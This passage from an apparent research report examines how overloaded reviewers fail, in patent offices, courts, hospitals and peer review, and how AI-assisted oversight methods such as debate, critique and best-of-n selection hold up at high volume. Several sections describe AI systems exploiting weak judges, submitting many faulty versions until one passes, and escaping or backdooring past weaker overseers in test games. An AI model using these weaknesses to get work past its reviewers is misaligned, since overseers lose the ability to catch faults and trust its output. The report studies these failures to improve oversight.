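Changing the law would not by itself solve this. If courts ruled that machine-written text never counts as prior art, an examiner would still have to read a plausible text to find out whether a machine had written it, unless the publisher had labelled it or the search tool had removed it. If courts ruled that it does count, some of the reading would be worthwhile, because the examiner might find a valid reason to reject the application. The main danger would then be that inventors could lose patents to descriptions no one had noticed until a lawyer went looking for them. Yordy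 fears that inventors would then keep their inventions secret, though there are no data on whether any have.

All Prior Art probably did little of this damage, because its texts can only dilute a search that includes them, and examiners mostly search patents and technical literature. Neither project can be used to check this, since Cloem was a business, All Prior Art was a demonstration, and neither had a control group. No study has measured the effect of machine-written prior art on examination. Researchers could measure it by giving examiners the same application with and without such text in their search results, then comparing how often they found a document known to defeat the application.

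### Text that makes sense

The early projects were easy to dismiss because their output was nonsense, but that is largely not true of current language models. *PatentWriter* (2025) gave six models, including the now outdated GPT-4, the first claim of a patent and asked for an abstract. The models produced faithful abstracts in a suitable style. The inventions already existed, so the test did not show whether the models could come up with new ones. In October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often preferred AI-drafted patents to human-drafted ones, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Both companies develop AI, so their lawyers are not neutral judges.

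Writing coherent disclosures in bulk would also be affordable. The anonymous essay from 2026 gives the example of combining 500 machine-learning techniques with 200 industries and 50 ways of deploying them. At ten cents each, the resulting five million descriptions would cost $500,000. The essay assumes that one in ten would be good enough to count as prior art, but describes this figure as a guess. Even at one in a hundred, there would be 50,000 usable texts at $10 each. The other 4.95 million would remain among the texts examiners search, and many would look just as convincing.

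The proposed rules also differ on whether coherent machine-written text counts as prior art. Hattenbach and Glucoft would count it if the collection as a whole was good. Yordy would count it if the AI had tested its own ideas in simulation, which was a remote prospect in 2021 but is much less so now. Villasenor would exclude it, however good, until a person had understood it.

Villasenor's rule has one advantage that doesn't depend on quality. US law gives inventors a year to apply for a patent after publishing their own invention, but the publication immediately stops anyone else from patenting it. He describes how a company could exploit this by publishing a vast database, using AI to find the promising ideas in it and applying for patents on those within the year. Meanwhile, competitors could not patent anything in the database. Hosting it would cost the company about $460 a month at 2023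 prices. Under Villasenor's rule, text that nobody had understood would not count as prior art, so the database would block no one. To reserve the ideas, the company would have to file applications on them and pay a fee for each.

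## Overloaded reviewers in science, courts and medicine

Patent examiners who have less time grant more patents, and granting is their default. If overload generally pushes reviewers towards the default, an overloaded journal would reject too many papers, because its default is to reject. Appeal courts, hospitals and scientific conferences have different defaults, so evidence from them can help test this explanation.

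### Appeal courts

In the US, a district court's ruling stands unless the losing party persuades an appeal court to overturn it. According to *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011), some appeal judges had long suspected that growing caseloads made their courts overturn fewer rulings. Reversal rates had fallen over the decades, but this proved little, because the additional appeals may have been weaker.

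Huang found a better test in a surge of deportation appeals. In 2002 the Justice Department set out to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases, and many of the people who lost appealed. Most of their appeals went to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California. Caseloads in those two courts rose by more than 40 percent, while the other appeal courts were barely affected.

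Huang excluded the immigration cases and looked at civil appeals, such as contract and copyright disputes, which were unrelated to the surge but were decided by the same courts. Using quarterly figures from late 1997 to late 2005, Huang compared the change in the two courts that received the surge with the change in nine others.

Three years into the surge, the share of civil appeals ending in full or partial reversal was about 4 percentage points lower in each flooded court than it would otherwise have been. The rates had been about 10 percent in the Second Circuit and 13 percent in the Ninth, so this was a drop of roughly a third. The drop was similar when Huang excluded cases involving people without lawyers or the federal government.

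Only two courts were flooded, so some other change particular to them could have produced this result. But the Second Circuit had gone through a separate crisis a few years earlier, when five of its 13 judgeships were vacant. Reversals fell as the seats emptied and rose again after the Senate filled four of them in 1998. Politics cannot easily explain both changes, because the departures and the new appointments each raised the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents.

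The likely reason is the same as at the patent office. Huang quotes a judge who warned that affirming a ruling can be tempting because reversing it requires "a time-consuming, researched opinion".

Huang does not conclude that the courts made more mistakes. A judge with little time may be right to trust the trial judge, who knows the case better, and a hurried court that tried to scrutinise every ruling might overturn some sound ones. No second court decides the same appeals, so researchers cannot compare decisions as they can when US and European patent offices assess the same inventions.

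The change was also hard to notice. Litigants kept filing civil appeals at much the same rate, and the courts' formal standards of review don't explain a fall and a rebound within two years. The civil cases suffered because of a surge in a different category, so an institution that monitors only the category that surged could miss the damage. Similarly, a software team with too much AI-written code to review might start checking its human-written code less carefully.

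### Radiologists at double speed

A medical experiment published in 2015 measured errors more directly. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed (10 percent) and 16 in 60 at double speed (about 27 percent). Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

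The experimenters chose the speed and assigned the scans at random, so the objections about promotion and experience that complicate the patent studies do not apply here. But this was a small pilot study, and radiologists who hurry on instruction may skip different steps from those who face a long list of patients. A count of misses also cannot show whether the radiologists became more willing to call a scan normal, which would be a move towards the default, or just read less accurately.

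AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study of ordinary hospital work that found no sign that faster reporting led to more errors. Radiologists spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT examinations they reported wrongly and 25.0 minutes on comparable ones without errors. For 30 X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. This is weak evidence against the experiment's result, because difficult scans take longer and produce more mistakes, which could hide any harm from haste.

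### When the default is not the easy way out

Hospital discharge is a harder test of the idea that overload makes the default outcome more likely. Patients stay in hospital until someone decides to discharge them, so if the idea were right, busy hospitals would keep patients longer.

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, found the opposite in a US teaching hospital. They studied 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, who stayed 12.9 days on average, and adjusted for age, illness and type of operation. When the unit was 10 percent fuller, patients left about 20 percent earlier in one model and 0.7 days earlier in another. The two estimates differ widely in size.

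*Past the Point of Speeding Up*, which covers 203 California hospitals over two years, found that stays grew longer as hospitals filled up. Beyond a tipping point, however, hospitals sent patients home early to relieve the congestion. Doctors appear to stop keeping patients by default once they urgently need the beds.

Patent examiners facing a deadline did something similar when they issued hasty rejections, even though the default is to grant. A better rule is therefore that overload pushes reviewers towards whatever finishes a case with the least immediate work. At the patent office and in the appeal courts, this is usually also the default decision, because the law requires reviewers to justify an objection, while in a full hospital it is discharging the patient.

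Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied the trauma department of a large city hospital. They found that busier doctors classified a smaller share of their patients as high-severity, which cost the hospital money. A doctor has to document that a case is severe, so busier doctors may have chosen the lower category because it was the default or because it took less work.

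Early discharge did little measurable harm in Kc and Terwiesch's study. Each day of early discharge was associated with 14 percent higher odds of dying in the 30 days after leaving hospital, but deaths in that period were so rare that this meant less than one additional death per thousand patients.

Kc and Terwiesch found that prolonged overwork in a hospital unit was associated with more patient deaths. An increase of ten percentage points in how much busier than usual the unit had been in the week before a patient arrived was associated with about 2.2 more deaths in hospital per 100 patients, compared with an average of 6.8. How full the unit was during the patient's own stay made no significant difference. The figures come from one hospital. Unusually sick patients may also arrive in clusters, and adjusting for known risks would not fully account for this.

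The staff's extra speed didn't last either. After a week in which the unit had been one percentage point busier than usual, new patients stayed about six hours longer. The hours of capacity C in the condition V × L ≤ C therefore depend on recent workload. An institution can exceed C for a few days by working faster, but then has less capacity while the staff recover.

### When faults are rare

Reviewers also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they have as much time as they want. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to this in 2005 with laboratory searches inspired by airport baggage screening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, people who missed about 10 percent of common targets missed 30 to 40 percent of the same targets when they became rare.

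Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this happens to professionals at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 breast radiologists. Even with these, only about 1 percent of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months after the last mammogram was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half of the scans showed cancer.

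| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy scans called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

The two settings also differed in that the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. The radiologists also worked quickly, reading 100 scans in about three hours, or less than two minutes each.

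Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on how rare targets affect people's judgments. When targets were rare, people could tell them from harmless items about as well, but needed much more evidence before reporting one. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because the largest changes came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

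Demanding more evidence can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, and *p* is the share of submissions that are faulty. The reviewer should object when

P(evidence if faulty) / P(evidence if sound) > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If half of the submissions are faulty and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, any evidence that favours a fault is enough to flag a submission. If only 1 percent are faulty, the evidence must be 99 times as likely to come from a faulty submission as from a sound one. But if a miss also does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, any evidence that favours a fault is again enough. The danger is that reviewers adjust for how rare faults are but not for how much harm a miss does.

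This matters when AI output is mostly good. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 submissions, and better AI cuts the faulty share from 10 percent to 1 percent. If reviewers kept catching 88 percent of the faulty submissions, wrong acceptances would fall from 120 to 12. If their detection rate dropped to 70 percent, as it did in the clinic, wrong acceptances would still fall, but only to 30. A fourfold rise in submissions would then bring the number back to 120.

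These are illustrations, since the experiments mostly involved searching images, and reading code or a proof may be different. Some laboratory misses are just slips. In one experiment, people caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A reviewer writing a report has more opportunity to correct mistakes than someone pressing a key, but the radiologists in the clinic wrote reports and still missed more cancers.

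Individual kinds of fault can also be rare. In one study, players of a game searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to see. Still, reviewers who often find one kind of bug in AI-written code may be poor at finding another that appears once in a thousand changes.

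More time per submission would probably not solve this problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out that researchers have found it hard to reduce. Feedback can make it worse: Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Reviewers who are repeatedly told that their approvals were correct may likewise become more inclined to approve.

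### Peer review was noisy before AI

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, or 26 percent. They repeated the experiment with 882 submissions in 2021, and the committees disagreed on 23 percent. In both years, roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5 percent on average.

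The conference grew from about 1,700 submissions in 2014 to about 9,100 in 2021, but its decisions did not become less consistent. It recruited many more reviewers over those years, so the result does not show that overload is harmless. Two committees could also agree more often because both had become equally careless. But much of the arbitrariness that authors complain about existed before language models could write a paper.

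NeurIPS also provides little evidence that overloaded reviewers in science reject a larger share of submissions. It accepted about a quarter of submissions in both years. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because conference organisers often aim for a similar acceptance rate each year and can reach it whatever their reviewers recommend. The journal that told an author it had rejected a manuscript unread, for lack of reviewers, acted as the idea predicts, but one letter doesn't show how common such rejections are.

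Some reviewers have responded by handing the work to AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software that detects AI-written text, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 conference of ICLR, another large AI meeting. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram has a commercial interest in the subject. The estimate does not show whether those reviewers were overloaded, were uninterested, or had read the paper and only wanted help with the writing. But it is a reason not to treat the number of reviews as a measure of human review capacity.

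### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. These references have become a convenient way to test peer review because non-experts can check whether a cited paper exists. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) built a program that searches for each reference in several databases and then on the web. They counted only references to works that did not exist or references that listed largely the wrong authors, and ignored minor errors such as a wrong year.

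About one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. Russinovich and colleagues found some even in papers that had won awards. Other counts are lower:

- *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citations in 1.07 percent of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences. The figure covers 2020 to 2025, so it includes years before AI writing was common, but the rate rose by 80.9 percent in 2025.
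- *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Between three and five reviewers had read each paper. Two of the citations still had "Firstname Lastname" where the authors should have been.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them were from the most recent meeting.

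The estimate of one in twenty is several times the rate implied by the 53 papers, since NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year. An automated search can mistake an obscure work for an invented one, and a list of known cases is bound to be incomplete. The increase is clearer than the exact rate. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, cites a separate count in which invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

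Published papers cannot show what share of invented references reviewers catch, because they contain only the ones reviewers missed. In a statement on its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics wrote that its reviewers had identified many non-existent references (ACL). The chairs of USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions for such references in one submission round for 2026.

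Sakai and colleagues point to reviewers' workload and lack of time as reasons these references get through. But 76.7 percent of the reviewers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they did not check references thoroughly. Reviewers have probably never done so, and it mattered less when almost every reference was real. AI has introduced a new kind of fault that reviewers were not checking for, and this would have happened even if the number of submissions had stayed the same.

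More reviewers with the same habits would therefore not have helped much. Checking references with a program would have helped, and it is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each.

### Judging by the author's name

Hurried reviewers might also fall back on an author's reputation, which is known to influence reviewers. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance manuscript to several hundred reviewers. Of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's name on it, 23 percent recommended rejecting it, compared with 65 percent of those who saw only the name of his little-known co-author.

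The experiment did not vary the reviewers' workload, so it does not show that overload makes this bias worse. There is still reason to expect that it does, because reviewers who are short of time can still read a name. Kusumegi and colleagues found that polished writing has become a poorer guide to the quality of research, which leaves editors with fewer quick clues. Hiding authors' names would remove another clue without giving reviewers more time to judge the work itself.

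The table sets out when each kind of failure appears and how good the evidence is that overload causes it.

| Failure | When it appears | Evidence that overload causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | Objecting takes more work than approving | Strong for patents, fairly good for appeal courts |
| Refusal without a proper reading | Refusing takes less work, or the applicant can come back | Good for patent examiners near a deadline, anecdotal for journals |
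| Missed rare faults | Reviewers have come to expect that nothing is wrong | Happens even without time pressure |
| Reliance on reputation | Reviewers can see who the author is, and the work is slow to judge | Plausible but untested |

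## Scalable oversight methods at high volume

AI can also help people review its work. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for questions that are too hard for a person to judge alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls this "amplified oversight", because the usual term, "scalable oversight", can also mean overseeing a large number of items. A method designed for hard items also helps with volume if it reduces the time a person spends on each one.

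### What the human judge does

In a debate between two AI systems, each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's answer, so the person judging doesn't have to find them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after three rounds of argument, during which they could question the debaters. Each task took about 11 minutes.

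In critique, an AI system lists the problems it finds in a piece of work. The reviewer checks each one, deletes the mistaken ones and adds any the system missed. A longer list is more likely to include the real problem, but it also contains more false alarms, which take time to dismiss.

Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking system that breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each and selects quotations, so a person can compare one claim with one piece of evidence. But a report that takes five hours to check still takes five hours when it is divided into thirty ten-minute parts. The reviewer saves time only by skipping most of the parts, which is safe only if something reliable picks out the ones that need attention.

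### Checking one step of a long argument

In some forms of debate, the opponent chooses which part a person checks. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves how little the person then has to judge under ideal conditions. One of its examples is an AI system that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every draft in full would be far too expensive.

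The simplest version works as follows:

1. System A solves the problem and writes down every step.
2. System B looks for a mistake and, if it finds one, names the step.
3. A person judges only that step. B wins if the step is wrong, and A wins if it is right.

If A reached a false answer, at least one step must be wrong, and B can point to it. If A was honest, any step B points to will be sound. Checking only the step B points to is therefore enough to judge A's answer, however many steps the solution has.

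Let T be the number of steps and l the length of a question put to a person. The theorem says that a protocol exists with these costs:

- work for each honest AI system: O(T log T)
- time for the judge: O(l log T)
- human judgements: O(1)

The O notation describes how fast a quantity grows, ignoring constant factors. O(1) means the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest system does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does much less. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This version requires cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each system, and the copies cannot coordinate their answers.

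Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements on which people may disagree. Suppose A is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. A must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75 percent. If B disputes the estimate, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

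The number of judgements in this version is O(K²), where K measures how strongly the final answer depends on small shifts in human opinion. It stays fixed as the computation gets longer, provided K does, but it can be enormous. With K equal to 1, the published protocol calls for

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

judgements of one disputed step, because it has to estimate the share of raters who agree to within about 0.17 percentage points. At a minute each, this would occupy about 200 reviewers for a year. The proof only needs the number to be fixed, not small, and a practical system could probably make do with far fewer. But "constant" in the theorem does not mean "quick".

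The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that people could check the whole argument given enough time. A dishonest system might construct an argument whose flaw is too hard for its opponent to find. People can also get the disputed step wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for the possibility that a person carries out a check incorrectly, and its guarantees depend on how often that happens. Overloaded reviewers would presumably make such errors more often.

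Later theory has reduced other costs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge must read. For a computation made up of s simple logical operations, the judge needs at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. With about a million operations, this is 23 bits: 20 to learn which operation the opponent disputes, and three to check its output against its two inputs. Doubling the length of the computation adds a single bit. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives doubly-efficient protocols that need only one AI system instead of two.

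### A million questions

These theorems limit only the human work per question, so the total still grows with the number of questions. A judge who reads 23 bits per question would read 23 million bits for a million questions.

Suppose an institution has a million items to review each year, and each takes five hours. The work takes 5 million hours, or about 3,100 reviewers at 1,600 hours each. If AI help cuts the time per item to ten minutes, about 104 reviewers are enough. Under the condition V × L ≤ C, the original 3,100 reviewers could instead handle 30 times the volume. If volume doubles every year, it will reach that limit in just under five years.

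Human work can stop growing with the number of submissions if people take part only in training. In a 2023 proposal, people judge disputed steps while AI systems learn to debate. Once in use, the systems still debate every question, but no person judges the debates, and users trust one system's answer unless the other objects. People tend to miss rare faults, but faults should be common enough in the disputed steps they judge during training to avoid this problem.

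The drawback is that nobody has reviewed any particular answer. An answer's reliability depends on whether B has learned to find flaws, including in kinds of work that did not come up in training. This might be acceptable for checking millions of search results, but it would not satisfy a law that requires a human decision in each case. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company that has documented using such protocols in production.

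### Did the experiments measure time?

Most experiments on AI-assisted oversight concern accuracy. OpenAI trained an early critic model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reported that CriticGPT caught more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors did. Contractors who used it wrote more complete reviews than those working alone and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

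The critic also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Second reviewers who saw its objections to these answers agreed in 24 percent of cases that the answer had a substantial problem. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings 6 percent of the time. Contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a review. The main results concern the quality of these reviews, not whether the critic made them faster.

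Debate experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates between people and 74 percent after human consultancy. The difference disappeared with the AI debaters of the time. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found 70.1 percent accuracy with AI debate and 60.0 percent with AI consultancy.

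*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy did not improve it. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent but takes several people's time for each question.

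At 11 minutes each, a million debates would occupy about 115 reviewers for a year. At 70 percent accuracy, they would get about 300,000 answers wrong. Trained reviewers should do better than these participants, who were judging deliberately difficult questions outside their expertise.

A few recent studies compared reviewing time with and without AI help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking whether court cases meet the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed scientific papers. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) concerns AI-made video advertisements. The table's last column is calculated only from the change in time.

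| Task | Change in reviewing time | Change in what reviewers found | Volume the same staff could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 26% less | Accuracy up 5.3 percentage points | 1.35 times as much |
| Scientific papers | From 95.6 to 24.8 minutes | From 5.6 to 9.4 issues per paper | 3.9 times as much |
| Video advertisements | From 2.9 to 4.1 minutes | Share of scenes marked as showing the product wrongly up 31 points | 0.7 times as much |

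AI help made reviewers of advertisements slower, perhaps because it gave them more to check. They also marked more scenes, which the extra time alone did not explain. In unaided reviews that took at least 4.1 minutes, reviewers still marked only 35 percent of scenes, compared with 65 percent for the majority of assisted reviewers. But assisted reviewers could accept an AI finding with one click, so more marks do not necessarily mean more accurate reviews. An institution that adopts such a tool to improve the quality of its reviews may need more reviewers because each review takes longer.

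Gains from AI help may also fade. Jain and colleagues studied sentences that their fact-checking model was unsure about. Showing raters only the search results and evidence made them more accurate, while showing them the model's verdict led them to rely on it too much. After the raters gained practice, the evidence no longer helped and the verdicts made them less accurate.

None of these experiments varied how many items each reviewer had to judge, so they don't show whether AI help still works when reviewers are overloaded, or whether reviewers start accepting the AI's findings without reading them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to judge 10, 30 or 100 items a day, with or without AI help, and planting known faults to measure the detection rate.

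Each item may also take longer to review as AI improves. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI systems on freelance projects, gave evaluators up to 20 minutes to decide whether a system had completed a project. The paper predicts that evaluation will take longer as AI work becomes more complex and comes closer to succeeding.

### When AI systems do the overseeing

Weaker AI systems could replace people as overseers of stronger ones, so reviewer hours would no longer limit oversight. Engels and three co-authors tested this in games between an overseer and an AI system trying to defeat it. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead normally wins about 91 percent of the time. They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

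| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who chose at random would score 50 percent. The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where each system checks one slightly stronger than itself. They come from prompted role-play with older models, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The tests also had no human reviewers, so they could not measure reviewer time.

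The study's mathematics does bear on volume. If oversight fails with probability p each time, and the failures are independent, the chance of getting through n rounds without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If oversight fails in 1 percent of rounds, the chance of no failure falls to about half after 69 rounds. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of no failure over a million rounds is only 37 percent. Avoiding every failure matters most where a single wrong acceptance would do irreversible harm. Where institutions can repair mistakes, the number of failures matters more.

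Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of one model, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but it did not reliably help the others. An institution that replaces human judges with AI may therefore not keep the gains that debate brings to human judges.

### Choosing the best-looking of many

A company can have an AI system write 100 versions of a program, let an automated judge score them, and send only the highest-scoring version to a human reviewer. This cuts the number of human reviews by 99 percent, but it also selects for the judge's mistakes, since a version may score highest because the judge overrated it rather than because it is the best. The more versions there are, the more likely it is that the judge has badly overrated one.

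Suppose each score is the version's true quality plus a random error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead comes from error. The table shows how far each score and quality value is from that of the average version, in standard deviations of true quality.

| Versions to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
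|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In this model, more versions still produce a better winner, but the judge increasingly overrates that winner. Real judges can do worse, because some outputs exploit a particular weakness in their scoring.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large AI model as a stand-in for what people really want, trained other models to imitate its ratings, and then selected the outputs that the imitators scored highest. The imitators' scores kept rising. By the large model's standard, quality first improved and then declined. For picking the best of n outputs, the improvement followed the curve

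true improvement = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from typical ones, and α and β depend on the judge. The improvement peaks at d = α / (2β), after which choosing from more outputs makes the result worse. Better judges delay the decline.

The same thing can happen when AI systems learn from a judge's decisions. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues, who found that training with debate led to less of this exploitation than a standard method that uses AI feedback. An opponent that points out flaws therefore seems to reduce the exploitation but not eliminate it.

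Resubmission has a similar effect. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of faulty submissions, a faulty program has a 10 percent chance of getting through. An AI system that submits ten different faulty versions has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, if the reviewer's mistakes on them are independent. Writing ten versions used to be too much work for most people, but an AI system can do it in minutes.

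### Code review at AI companies

AI companies face this volume of submissions in their own work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude writes it.

A large enough increase in code would cancel out even a 30-fold saving in review time. Suppose an engineer's code used to take five hours to review, and AI lets the engineer submit 45 times as much. At one-thirtieth of the time per line, the review would take seven and a half hours. Lines of code are a crude measure, since some need much less scrutiny than others, but reviewers would have to skip many of them to keep up.

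Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also measured review in public AI projects, using between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose 183 percent. Over roughly the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for code with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent for other code.

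These figures roughly fit reviewers writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Human-written code may have lost attention too, just as civil appeals did when deportation cases surged in two US appeal courts. But the detector misses some AI use, so some of the "other" code was probably AI-written. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems. The data don't show how many faults reviewers missed.

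About 80 percent of changes without detected AI use still received formal review, about the same share as in 2024. A manager who looked only at that share would have missed the decline in review for accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. Humans reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024, and less than 30 percent later.

Reviewers who don't have time to read the work may leave the reading to AI. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, also quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that there was really no choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. The researcher said people were still reading the code one or one and a half generations earlier. One person's remark doesn't show how common the practice is.

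### Approving what agents do

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, add another kind of review. Many can ask for permission before actions such as deleting files. If one person supervises 20 agents and each asks every ten minutes, the person gets 120 requests an hour and has at most 30 seconds for each.

The agent waits until somebody answers, so the default is safe here. Overloaded users are still likely to approve too much, because approving takes one click and refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. Crowded hospitals similarly send patients home early, even though staying is the default.

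If users approve 95 percent of AI agents' requests, the requests may be sensible or the users may have stopped reading them. A company could tell the difference by planting some requests that users ought to refuse and measuring how many they catch.

Some companies are moving towards fewer approvals. Bodkin and colleagues describe how Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, divides AI adoption into stages. In the most advanced stage, hundreds to thousands of agents run and people step in only for exceptions. Cherny places Anthropic one stage earlier, where people already manage by exception. This saves time, but a person or system has to identify the exceptions.

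The problem grows when agents work with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. Oversight saturates when reviewers have more work than they can handle, as in an overloaded patent office, but agents can cause this within minutes.

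The review load can also grow faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950, or 110 times as many. Most pairs may never interact, but a reviewer who checks each agent separately could miss a fault that arises only between two of them.

A company that runs every agent in a system can pause them while its reviewers catch up. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations lose this control when their agents share an environment with other organisations' agents, and that no central authority governs all the agents on the open internet. An organisation there can slow down its own agents, but it cannot stop others from sending it work and can only decide how much to accept.

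## Limiting what enters the queue

Preprint servers, research funders and software projects have begun to limit how much each person may submit, and patent offices have long charged extra for applications that take the most work. These limits matter most where review is poor, because poor review attracts weak submissions.

### How hasty review attracts weak work

Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, explain why with a model of research grants. An application costs the researcher c, mainly in time, and a grant is worth v. The researcher applies if

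v × (chance of winning) ≥ c

When reviewers judge accurately, researchers with weak projects know they would lose and don't apply. When review is noisier, winning depends more on luck and less on merit. Adda and Ottaviani prove that if a funder has a fixed number of grants, noisier review always brings in more applications.

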